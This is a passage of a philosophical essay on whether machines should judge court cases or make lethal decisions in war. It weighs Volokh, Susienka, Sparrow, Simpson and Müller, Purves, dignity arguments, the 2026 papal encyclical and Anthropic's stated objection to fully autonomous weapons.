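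The losing party usually gets an explanation from the judge and a chance to appeal. A machine could produce the explanation, and a higher court could correct its mistakes. But the machine could not be ashamed of those mistakes or care about its reputation. The court service that installed it would have to answer in its place, both for choosing the system and for the results. Juries already work in much the same way, since the state answers for the jury system and no juror answers for the verdict.

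A defender of the argument could reply that juries are a special case. Jurors need not explain themselves because they are ordinary citizens, chosen by lot, who could have been in the defendant's position. Judges must give reasons because they are officials who hold power for decades. On this view, whoever passes judgment must be either an equal of the person judged or answerable to him, and a machine is neither. This position seems stronger than either criterion alone, although it does not account for the judge who writes only "Affirmed".

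Others reserve judging for persons by definition. Torrecilla Pinero claims that moral judgment is constitutively personal, so delegating it leaves no subject who judges, though he welcomes algorithms that assist with it. He derives this claim from five axioms, including that responsibility is constitutive. Somebody who thinks a court mainly needs sound decisions would reject that axiom, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who disagreed at the start.

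### Bearing the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), grants the machine more than most critics do. She supposes that it reaches the same conclusions as human experts, free of bias and with clear legal accountability, and argues that handing it high-stakes decisions would still degrade human dignity. She distinguishes her concern from the responsibility gap, the worry that nobody is to blame when a machine errs, because hers applies to correct decisions too. Her argument about the person judged has this structure:

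1. Everyone is entitled to recognition respect, the respect due to people simply because they are moral agents.
2. When a decision goes to the core of someone's life, this respect requires a person who bears its moral weight, endorsing it for this individual while aware of what it will do to him.
3. A machine cannot bear that weight, because it is not conscious of itself and does not share human vulnerability.
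4. So a defendant whom a machine sentences misses something he is owed, even if the sentence is right.

Susienka thinks judges especially owe this, because their role already puts them in a relationship with the defendant. A clerk who only reads out the machine's conclusion does not provide it.

Many human judges don't supply it either. A magistrate with forty cases in a morning may hardly look up, and appeal judges often work from papers and never see the prisoner. Jurors do better, because although they give no reasons, they sit in the room with the defendant for days and may well lose sleep over him. Susienka worries about weight spread so thinly through a community that no one notices carrying it, but a jury of twelve is probably small enough for each juror to notice. She could say that the hurried magistrate fails in his duty. Her criterion would then condemn some human judging along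 with all machine judging, and it would give a court a reason to reduce his caseload.

A person slights you if they could have recognised you and did not bother, but a machine cannot slight you because it cannot recognise anyone. If there is a slight, it comes from the people who sent the defendant to the machine, so their reasons matter. A state that gave rich defendants a judge and poor ones a program would plainly be showing contempt. Contempt is harder to see in a state that gave everybody the program because it convicted fewer innocent people. Susienka replies that treating everyone alike would still deny them recognition. But an innocent man would surely give up a good deal of recognition for a lower risk of conviction. A guilty woman facing a life sentence has less to gain from extra accuracy, and might reasonably want a human being to face her when the sentence is announced.

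Susienka also objects that a machine judges people by statistics about things like where they live or what their parents did, and that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". This is too strong, because courts also rely on generalizations about kinds of people. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, the main defender of machine judges, observes that courts distrust a witness who is a litigant's close friend, because experience suggests that friends tend to be biased. Susienka's objection works better against programs that use a few crude facts than against one that weighs everything in the file.

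Her other argument is about the people who should have decided. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy fails when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" because their contribution no longer matters. A judge who has to impose the same penalty week after week may begin to doubt that it is just, and her doubts may reach the legislature. If citizens and judges leave such decisions to machines, Susienka expects them to lose the habit of asking whether the decisions are just. This is partly a prediction, and one could check it by comparing places that automate with places that do not. The argument also applies to panels and juries, since jury service gives thousands of people some practice in judging.

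She wants a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and leaves the choice of cases to public deliberation. She doesn't rule out machine judges altogether. She accepts that a country might decide they are its best option, all things considered, and she would not stop a defendant from choosing a machine after a history of biased treatment.

### Volokh's persuasion test

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues that what we want from a judge is sound decisions with good reasons, and he proposes to accept anything that provides them. His machine begins as a courtroom interpreter, then writes briefs for lawyers, then drafts opinions for judges, and becomes a judge only after its drafts have proved reliable.

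The test for each promotion is a contest, which he names after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A computer and, say, ten average human performers do the same ten tasks. A panel of experts, for example retired judges, assesses the results without knowing which contestant is the computer. The computer passes if it does at least as well as the average human in the relevant pool. It doesn't have to be perfect, since the people it would replace aren't. But a candidate for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appeal judges.

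For questions of law, the panel's criterion is persuasion. Each member says whether an opinion convinced him that its result was right. Volokh avoids asking which opinions are correct, because experts disagree about that, and a single expert may find several outcomes defensible. The program uses the same criterion to pick a result. It writes the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, then issues the one that the panel would find most persuasive. A program that can write winning briefs for lawyers needs only a further part that compares drafts.

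The organisers test findings of fact differently. They choose cases in which they know who was lying, perhaps from evidence that emerged later, show the contestants the recorded testimony, and count the correct answers.

Volokh then responds to critics who say that a machine cannot really follow rules because it has no commitment to them. He imagines two machines. Judge Hal applies legal rules written by its programmers, while Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and filters them against the precedents. If Robby's opinions more often convince the panel that they fit the law, Volokh would appoint Robby. On compassion, he argues similarly that the panel can pick the most compassionate opinions as well as the most logical ones, and that a defendant benefits from compassionate judgments whether or not the judge is capable of compassion. On sincerity, he concedes that a machine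 has no real views to express and that its explanation may not match the process that produced its decision, but he thinks that human judges often cannot tell why they believed a witness either.

He also thinks a machine would owe the parties more explanation than human judges give, because nobody can rely on its character or its oath. And it would be easier to check for prejudice. Testers can give it a case, make it forget the case, and then present the same case with a defendant of another race, which they can't do with a human judge.

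The test's weak point is that a good enough writer can persuade people of either side. Suppose a tenant reported a broken boiler nine days late, and the law asks whether the delay was reasonable. The program writes an opinion for the landlord that would convince 80% of the panel, and one for the tenant that would convince 78%. It issues the first and scores well, but the panel would have accepted the opposite result almost as readily. A high score may then show mainly that the program writes well. Volokh trusts retired judges to see through eloquence because lawyers have used it on them for decades. A better safeguard would be to show the panel the strongest opinion for each side, as he suggests doing when a program only drafts for a human judge.

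Jurors give no reasons, so the persuasion test cannot compare them with a machine. Volokh would instead compare how accurately jurors and the machine find facts. He accepts that some people will want human jurors anyway, for their democratic legitimacy, and suggests keeping them as a safety valve for litigants who ask. This would affect few cases, since juries decided fewer than 3% of criminal filings and fewer than 0.6% of civil ones in the American states he looked at. Because juries decide so few cases, role reversibility, whose best example is the jury, describes a small part of what American courts do.

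### Experiments with language models

In 2019, Volokh was writing about software that did not yet exist. Researchers have since given language models cases previously given to judges.

The best-known comparison, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges had 55 minutes to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experimenters varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent had no detectable effect. Posner and Saran gave the same materials to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, and sympathy did not. Rewording the instructions did not make it decide more like the judges. Law students who had taken the same test had decided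 much as GPT-4o did.

The 31 judges were split among four versions of the case, about eight to each, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent. It also used only one case, under a body of law that few American judges know well. The finding about sympathy is more troubling, because the judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's personal characteristics. Anyone who assessed those reasons by their persuasiveness would have missed what influenced the decisions. The experimenters found it only by varying the defendant, which supports Volokh's proposal to test machines in this way. It also suggests that persuasiveness alone is not an adequate test for human or machine judges.

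Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary dispute, about which state's law governed the damages after a car accident. Other researchers had already given the same case to 61 federal judges. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so in about half of their decisions. Some of the judges, though, had to apply a flexible standard instead of a fixed rule, and departing from the expected answer under such a standard is not necessarily a mistake.

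Judges have more discretion in sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares several models with human judges and uses the judges' average sentence as the benchmark, since nobody knows the correct one. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did. The researchers infer that the models come closer to any plausible correct sentence, but a model can be closer to the average and still be further from the correct sentence. Suppose three judges give two, four and nine years. Their average is five, and they miss it by 2.7 years on average, while a program that gives six misses it by one. If the correct sentence was three years, the judges are still wrong by 2.7 years on average, but the program is wrong by three. The study is good evidence that the models are consistent, which matters to a defendant whose sentence would otherwise depend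 on which judge he got, but it cannot show that the models are right where the judges tend to be too harsh.

None of these experiments measures whether people would accept a machine's verdict. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested this earlier, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2023), by describing legal proceedings to several thousand Americans and varying whether a person or a machine decided. People rated the human proceedings as fairer. This difference is usually called the human-AI fairness gap, the term the legal commentator David Lat uses in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*. The gap shrank when the machine held a hearing or gave a decision that people could understand, and some machine proceedings with these features seemed no less fair than human proceedings without them. Much of the preference for human judges appeared to come from a belief that they were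 more accurate and thorough.

An objection based on that belief would weaken if machines earned a better record. But the participants were reading about other people's cases, and someone facing prison may care more about who is listening. Public opinion can also change. Volokh points out that 62% of Americans disapproved of in vitro fertilisation in 1969 and only 28% did in 1978. Those figures don't show whether the practice was right, and a hearing before a machine might feel fair without giving people the recognition Susienka thinks they are owed.

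### Whether stricter judging is better judging

If a judge's whole job is to follow the law, GPT-4o judged the war crimes appeal better than the federal judges did. Posner and Saran resist this conclusion. Norton and Rapoport (2025), in *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, quote them as suggesting that a judge's ability to depart from rules may be a strength. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary of their study that the language model Claude wrote and they lightly edited, makes the point more firmly. It recommends that AI support human judgment and not try to replicate all of it, because that judgment has something AI by its nature cannot reproduce. But one experiment with one model cannot support a claim about the nature of AI.

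In the war crimes case, strictness does look better. The appeal depended on a point of law, to which the defendant's likeability was irrelevant. A judge who favours likeable defendants may call this humanity, but unlikeable defendants then get worse results under the same law and never learn why.

Sentencing is different, because the law often requires the judge to consider remorse, illness or a hard childhood. A program that ignored these things would be applying the law badly, however rigid it was. Aristotle thought that in cases the lawmaker did not foresee, a judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if he had been present. If a park bans vehicles and an ambulance drives in to reach a man who has collapsed, fining the driver would be strict but bad judging.

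The hardest cases arise when the law is clear and wicked. Susienka cites the US Fugitive Slave Act, which required people to return those who had escaped from slavery, and juries that acquit against the law. She follows the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to obey it. A machine that never departed from the law would have sent every fugitive back. But a judge who feels free to depart from the law may also do so for worse reasons, and in the experiment the judges leaned towards a defendant merely because he seemed sympathetic.

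So stricter judging is better when the law gives a tolerable answer, as it probably does in most disputes about money. Stricter judging isn't necessarily better when the law leaves a choice or when following it would be monstrous. That doesn't show that only a person can judge such cases well, and a test like Volokh's could include them.

### What courts allow

Judges already use language models. *The "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) recounts how Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law, put the paragraph in his judgment, and called the tool "jolly useful". The American judge Kevin Newsom has experimented in at least two opinions with asking models what key terms mean. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the claim that this makes interpretation more objective. A judge still chooses the model and the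 wording of the question, so his preferences can enter through those choices, where a reader is less likely to look for them.

Other judges are wary. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reproduces a passage in which a US appeals court discussed a trial judge's newspaper interview about using AI in an election case. The court quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". Posner himself said in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that models were unlikely to replace human judges soon.

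The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research facts and law or apply the law to facts. This classification will bring duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. It does not cover purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments. Recital 61, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, says that AI tools may support judges but must not replace them, and that final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity". Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves.

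China's Supreme People's Court went further in a December 2022 opinion. Chinese courts may use AI for reference, but it may not decide in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. The judge remains responsible for the decision, and parties may decline AI assistance. Since better performance would not lift the ban, the court is reserving the role on principle, and the rule about responsibility suggests that its criterion is answerability.

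Both sets of rules depend on the human judge actually deciding. Susienka doubts that judges would often override a machine, given the pressure to save time and the trouble they would face if they overrode it and were wrong. She mentions COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Its makers did not intend it to be used alone, but she thinks it often is. She also quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who fears that human supervisors will become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for systems they only partly control.

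If a judge signed 400 machine drafts in a row without changing a word, Yeung would suspect that he had stopped reading them. Volokh would take the same record as a reason to promote the machine, because if its drafts never need correction, no judge is needed to correct them. A court could find out who was right by slipping in some drafts with serious errors and seeing whether the judge caught them.

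### Arbitration and consent

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision maker settle it instead of a court. Volokh expected machines to be used there first, since many businesses care more about time and money than about human empathy. He suggested that consumer groups and businesses could agree on a set of test cases and approve a program only if both sides were satisfied with its answers.

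The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider of arbitration, has since built one, which it launched in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties agree to resolve on documents alone. Its president, Bridget McCormack, reviewed complaints that lower courts had overlooked evidence when she was chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* describes her new decision maker as one that would make mistakes, as judges do, but would always have enough time for its cases. The system reads the submissions, sets out the claims and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it, so the system is closer to Volokh's drafting assistant than to his machine judge. In Europe it would probably count as high-risk, since recital 61 extends to arbitration with legal effects.

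Consent makes this easier because an arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement. If two builders choose a program with a human reviewer, their agreement gives the arrangement its authority, subject to the law of arbitration, and neither can complain that it was imposed on him. Consent also weakens each argument for a human judge. The builders submit to the procedure as equals because it would bind each of them whoever won. They can decide that they don't need anyone to feel the weight of a dispute over roof tiles. If they want someone to answer for mistakes, they can put that in the contract.

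Consent does not make the program accurate. American courts rarely set aside an arbitration award for an ordinary legal error, so a builder who loses because of a bad draft and a careless reviewer may have no remedy. Consent also counts for less when a customer gives it by clicking "I agree" to buy a phone. She has probably not read the clause, and the company may have chosen the program because it tends to favour companies.

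A criminal court does not need the defendant's agreement to try him. The state accuses him, condemns him in the public's name and can lock him up. His victim and the public also have an interest in how it does so, and his asking for a machine judge could not settle the matter for them. Susienka would let him have one, but the alternative he was offered would also matter. A man in jail awaiting trial who can have a machine tomorrow or a human judge in eleven months may choose the machine simply to get out.

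## The decision to kill in war

In war, a soldier may lawfully kill an enemy combatant who may have done nothing wrong, without the hearing a state must give a defendant before punishing him. But the soldier must distinguish combatants from civilians, spare anyone who surrenders, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Machines may one day follow these rules better than soldiers do, but many critics would still want a person to decide whether to kill.

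### Which decision the critics reserve

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone having to approve the strike. Once a person activates it, the weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target. Whoever launched it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A drone whose operator picks the target and fires by remote control is not autonomous in this sense. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

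War involves many decisions to kill. A government decides to fight, a general decides to attack a valley, and an officer decides to launch a weapon over it. Hardly anyone proposes to hand these decisions over to machines. The disputed decision is the last one, whether to attack a particular truck or person at a particular moment. Critics object most to autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit these weapons and any that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

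A person can also approve a strike without deciding very much. Journalists have reported that the Israeli army used two programs, Lavender and The Gospel, to list people and select targets in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) points out that such programs support targeting and should not automatically count as autonomous weapons. It also reports the worry that operators come to approve the computer's recommendations automatically. An officer who approves forty names in a morning is in much the same position as the judge who signs draft after draft. Anyone who wants a person to make the decision therefore has to say what that person must do.

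### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), imagines a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. An aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombs them anyway. It made no targeting error and knew what would happen. It had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should try, and rejects each candidate in turn:

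1. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets. And if it learns from experience, it will make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
2. The commanding officer accepted a risk when he sent the machine out, as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. But shells do not choose targets. If the machine really does, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and it is unfair to punish him for the result.
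3. The machine can be responsible only if we can punish it, and punishment requires suffering of a kind that would move us to sympathy. If we later found the machine innocent, we would have to feel that we had done it a serious wrong. Sparrow doubts that any machine will meet this condition. One that did would be a person, and sending it to war in place of soldiers would save nobody.

He adds the premise that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death. He argues that we owe our enemies at least this much, because otherwise we treat them like vermin, and because their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He concludes that using the machine would be unethical, since nobody can be responsible for what it does. Like the argument against machine judges, this one is based on answerability, but he says more about why the people who installed the machine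 cannot simply answer in its place.

Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who acts on his own but does not understand enough to deserve blame. He also considers requiring a human operator to approve every attack. He expects this to avoid the problem only for a while, because combat keeps getting faster and an enemy can jam the radio link to the operator. Once one country removes the operator, the others will have a strong incentive to follow.

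The responsibility gap appears only when a machine forms and revises something like beliefs and values of its own. Sparrow says that a missile that just finds its own way to a target raises no new ethical question. Diplomats would call a munition autonomous if it circled over a road and dived on anything with the heat and outline of a tank. But the officer who launched it chose the road and knew what it would attack, so he can be held responsible for it much as he is for shells.

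The argument also assumes that nobody else is responsible for what an autonomous agent does. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) reject this using Sparrow's own example, child soldiers. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, had children abducted and armed in Uganda and neighbouring countries. Simpson and Müller hold him and his adult lieutenants responsible for the children's killings. It is negligent to give a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it, just as it is negligent to give a learner driver the car keys and stay at home. Anyone who sends out a nearly autonomous robot is responsible for its killings in the same way.

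Kony is easy to blame, since unjust killing was the purpose of his operations. But if an officer had tested his robot for years and had every reason to expect it to spare prisoners, it would be hard to call him negligent if it bombed them.

### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller address the case of the careful officer by comparing weapons with bridges. An engineer has to build a bridge to a certain standard of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. An official inspects it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If it collapses because of too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. But if it collapses in rain so heavy that nobody should expect it more than once in 300 years, nobody is to blame for the tragic deaths, because building the bridge to survive such rain would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

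For some products, a single failure does not show whether the product meets its standard. Suppose a malaria drug should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand. If Andy takes it and hallucinates, we cannot tell whether the drug meets that standard until we know how many other patients did. The company is responsible for his hallucinations in the sense that it may owe him compensation, but he cannot blame it for selling a drug that is worth having overall.

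Governments could regulate weapons in the same way, by setting a standard for how reliably a robot must spare civilians. Engineers would be to blame for building a robot that fell short of the standard, and officers for using one outside the permitted conditions. If the right standard allowed the robot to attack one civilian for every hundred combatants, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death. Simpson and Müller accept this gap in blame but deny that it makes the weapon impermissible.

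Simpson and Müller set two conditions on the standard for robots that kill in war. The robots must put the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. These robots create a new danger, just as a dam above a village might burst, but the villagers gain if the dam drowns fewer of them than the river used to. It may seem unfair that robots remove all risk from one side's soldiers and leave some with the other side's civilians, but Simpson and Müller answer that the civilians are still safer than before. Refusing to reduce anyone's risk unless everyone's falls equally would be worse for the people at most risk.

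This does not give the relatives everything Sparrow thinks they are owed. A ministry could tell a widow which model killed her husband, what its error rate was and what compensation she would get, but it could not name anyone who had decided that he should die. The same is true after some accidents with ordinary bombs. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

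In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do. If a defence minister signed for every killing, a victim's widow would know who was responsible, and the minister could hardly call this unfair, having volunteered. Signing would not make the minister guilty of a massacre he had tried to prevent. But it would probably make him more careful about which robots he sent, and that care may matter more to people at risk than a conviction would.

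### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, thought that earlier philosophical arguments often failed to support the widespread dislike of autonomous weapons, and offered two new objections. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a set of rules that a machine could follow. This may have seemed more damaging in 2015 than it does now, because current AI systems learn from examples instead of depending on a written list of moral rules. To apply to these systems, the objection has to be that no amount of training could give a machine good moral judgment. If that means the machine will pick wrong targets, testers can check whether it does, and the objection is contingent on how well machines perform.

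Their other objection would apply even to a machine that never picked a wrong target:

1. Someone who takes a life ought to do so for reasons that justify it, for example that this man is about to shoot a prisoner.
2. To act for a reason, a being must have beliefs and desires, or must be able to treat a fact as counting in favour of an action.
3. A machine can do neither.
4. So something is morally wrong with its killings, even when every target is lawful.

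To support the first step, Purves and colleagues imagine a racist who joins the army because his country's invaders belong to an ethnic group he hates. His country is justly defending itself, and he kills only combatants and follows every rule, but he always kills out of hatred. They argue that if it is wrong to send him, it may be wrong to send a machine, which also kills lawful targets without acting for the right reasons.

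Armies have always sent racists to fight, and military courts do not usually punish a lawful shot because of its motive. One reason to keep the racist at home is that we doubt he would go on obeying the rules once he was alone with a prisoner, but the example stipulates that he is reliable. Many people would still prefer another recruit, though probably not if that recruit was a worse shot and would hit more civilians. A machine does not hate anyone, and having no reason to kill is not obviously as bad as having an evil one. A frightened conscript who fires because his sergeant shouted may not be thinking about what justifies the killing either.

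*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects both this argument and Sparrow's, and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. One difficulty for both arguments is identifying who makes the decision. If the machine cannot act for reasons, it is doubtful that it decides anything. The officer who launched it decided, and he may have had excellent reasons, such as stopping tanks that were shelling a town. If the machine does decide, it seems to have reasons of some sort. An objection on this ground requires a machine that is enough of an agent to make the decision instead of the officer, but not enough of one to have reasons for it. Sparrow thinks there are agents in between, and gives children as the example, but children do act for reasons.

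A critic could answer that the officer's reasons are too general, because he wanted to stop tanks and had no view about the particular crew that died. This may be true, but an artillery officer who fires at a map reference often knows no more about the people there.

### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, called in 2013 for a moratorium on such weapons. He argued that machines have no morality and cannot die, and so should not have the power of life and death over people. The philosopher Peter Asaro had argued a year earlier that killing is legitimate only if a human being has considered whether to take that life, so that nobody may delegate the decision to an automated process. Their shared argument goes roughly as follows:

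1. Every human being has a dignity that even a lawful killer must respect.
2. To respect it, the killer must recognise the target as a human being and be able to hold back for that reason.
3. A machine only matches data to a description, and the target has no one to appeal to.
4. So a killing by machine violates his dignity, even if a soldier could lawfully have killed him.

Susienka's argument about sentencing is similar, but a judge has time to consider the person before her, and soldiers in combat have that chance less often. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described seeing an enemy soldier run along a trench half dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot. He had come to shoot at "Fascists", and a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature. The law allowed him to fire, and a machine that followed the law would presumably have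 done so. One could program a machine to spare men who are holding up their trousers, but it would not recognise them as fellow creatures, and enemy soldiers would soon exploit the rule.

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied that people use the word "dignity" too loosely in this debate. It makes no difference to someone being bombed whether the aircraft had a pilot. If dignity rules out a killer who cannot see the victim's face, it also rules out artillery, submarines and most air raids, and few of Heyns's supporters want to ban all of those.

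Anti-personnel mines are a better comparison for the critics. A mine kills whoever steps on it, and Sparrow thinks mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. Many governments banned them under the 1997 Ottawa Treaty. But mines also kill farmers and children for decades after a war, which would be reason enough for a ban without any appeal to dignity. An autonomous weapon that attacked only soldiers and switched itself off after an hour would share the mine's lack of recognition but few of its other faults.

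Sparrow has since made respect central to his case. His later paper *Robots and respect* first reviews the debate about whether machines can distinguish lawful targets, then argues that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted ones, fail to express respect for enemy combatants, or even express disrespect. A reply with nearly the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls this difference illusory. Simpson and Müller add that convention largely determines what counts as an insult. They say only someone nostalgic for chivalry now objects to artillery as disrespectful, and they expect people to get used to robots too, as shoppers got used to self-checkout tills.

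The comparison with shopping is not very reassuring. People got used to the tills by using them every week without harm, and Simpson and Müller admit that weapons people rarely meet might never become familiar in this way. People have also got used to things that were wrong. But Simpson and Müller's point does count against using disgust as evidence. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, published by ICRAC, a group that campaigns for arms control of robots, describes an almost universal repugnance at machines that decide to kill, and proposes to use it as the "engine" of a global movement. It calls for a new "Principle of Human Control" and says openly that this principle may not be derivable from existing law or philosophy. Anyone who does not share the repugnance therefore still needs a reason to accept the principle.

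### *Magnifica Humanitas*

The fullest recent official statement of the case is *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical of Pope Leo XIV, which the Vatican released on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching, and this one is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) notes that the encyclical continues a series of appeals. Pope Francis had already spoken about autonomous weapons in 2024.

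The main passage is in paragraph 198, which the conference of US Catholic bishops, the USCCB, quotes in its own guidance on warfare. Leo writes that nobody can reduce moral judgment to calculation, because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. Therefore, he continues, "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". Written out in full, the argument needs five steps:

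1. Moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person.
2. An artificial system only calculates, and lacks all three.
3. So an artificial system cannot make moral judgments.
4. Lethal and irreversible decisions must be made through moral judgment, by whoever or whatever makes them.
5. So we may not entrust such decisions to artificial systems.

Leo states the first step and the conclusion, and his contrast with calculation implies the second. He does not state the fourth in this passage, and it is the step that defenders of autonomous weapons reject. Arkin, an American roboticist and the best-known of these defenders, thinks it is enough if the machine's decisions match what good moral judgment would require. If he is right, a machine without a conscience may decide whom to attack, just as a machine without a sense of hearing may tune a piano.

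The fourth step is also unclear about when the judgment must be made. Suppose an officer examines her conscience, accepts responsibility and launches a weapon that will attack only tanks, on one road, for one hour. She has made a moral judgment about a lethal decision. If that satisfies the premise, the encyclical permits some autonomous weapons. To exclude them, Leo would have to require a fresh judgment about every target and explain why an artillery officer may fire twenty shells at a wood after making only one judgment.

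The word "irreversible" is another difficulty. If a program allocates a donated kidney and surgeons transplant it, nobody can then give it to another patient. Leo may want a doctor to confirm the allocation, but an allocation made by the program does not obviously wrong anyone, especially if the program follows rules that doctors and patients agreed on.

Elsewhere, Leo writes that the decision to use lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", and that nobody may delegate it to opaque or automated processes. Engineers might meet the objection to opacity by building a system that explains its choices, but the objection to automation applies to any autonomous weapon. Catholics may accept the ban because the Church has the authority to teach it, but other readers will need an argument for the fourth step. The most likely arguments are that killing requires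 the right reasons or that it requires recognition of the victim, and these face the earlier objections about mines, artillery and the racist soldier.

### Thirty fewer civilian deaths

Arkin argues that robots should be able to behave better in battle than soldiers. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait to see whether an approaching man is armed, and it doesn't take revenge for a dead friend. According to Simpson and Müller, Arkin holds that using robots is justified as long as fewer people die than would if human soldiers fought. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey expects robots to do worse than soldiers. Simpson and Müller remark that most experts in the policy debate justify, or merely assert, their best estimates.

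Suppose Arkin's prediction is correct in one town of 100,000 civilians, and an army has to drive 200 enemy soldiers out of it. If the army sends soldiers, they will wrongly kill 40 civilians, spread evenly over the town, so each civilian has a 1 in 2,500 chance of dying. If it sends robots, they will wrongly kill ten, and each civilian's risk falls to 1 in 10,000. In either case, all 200 enemy soldiers will die fighting.

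Arkin would send the robots, because 30 more people survive. Simpson and Müller would send them too, provided ten deaths is the fewest the technology allows. If a software update the army never installed would have saved another four people, somebody is to blame for those four deaths.

Now suppose that the robots mistake fishing rods for rifles. They still kill ten civilians, but eight of these are among the 10,000 people who live by the river. Soldiers would have killed only four people there, so the risk by the river doubles from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 1,250, while everyone else becomes much safer. Arkin would still send the robots, because the total number of deaths is unchanged. Simpson and Müller would not, because the army could not justify to the families by the river a choice that makes them less safe so that others can be safer.

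Sparrow would refuse in both cases if the robots are autonomous enough to choose targets for their own reasons, because nobody could fairly be held responsible for the ten deaths or the 200. He would object less if the robots are simple, because their commander could be held responsible. The minister who accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do might change Sparrow's mind, but only if accepting responsibility is enough to make someone responsible.

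The case is hardest to decide for Purves and colleagues. They hold that none of the robots' 210 killings would be done for the right reasons, and that this counts against sending them. But they think other considerations can outweigh this, and 30 lives is a strong one. It would be strange to tell a mother that the army chose to send a soldier, who killed her son by mistake, because a soldier would act for good reasons.

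Heyns, Asaro and Leo would keep the robots out. They could say that respect for dignity limits what an army may do even to save lives, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. The dignity at stake here is that of the enemy soldiers. The civilians are better off with the robots, and most of them would presumably ask for them. The example assumes that 200 enemy soldiers die either way, but with the robots they lose whatever chance they had that someone like Orwell would decide not to shoot. If that chance is real, the human force would kill fewer than 200. Birnbacher would count the additional deaths in the total, but would not treat the manner of the other deaths as a separate wrong.

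### Anthropic's objection to today's systems

In early 2026, the US defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, let the military use its models "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. The reasons it gives in its own text differ from the Pope's view of machines and killing, though news coverage could easily leave the impression that the company shared that view.

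In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that partially autonomous weapons are vital to the defence of democracy, and that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he objects that current AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. Without proper oversight, he writes, such weapons cannot be relied on to show the critical judgment that professional soldiers show every day, and the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". Anthropic had offered to help the department make the systems more reliable.

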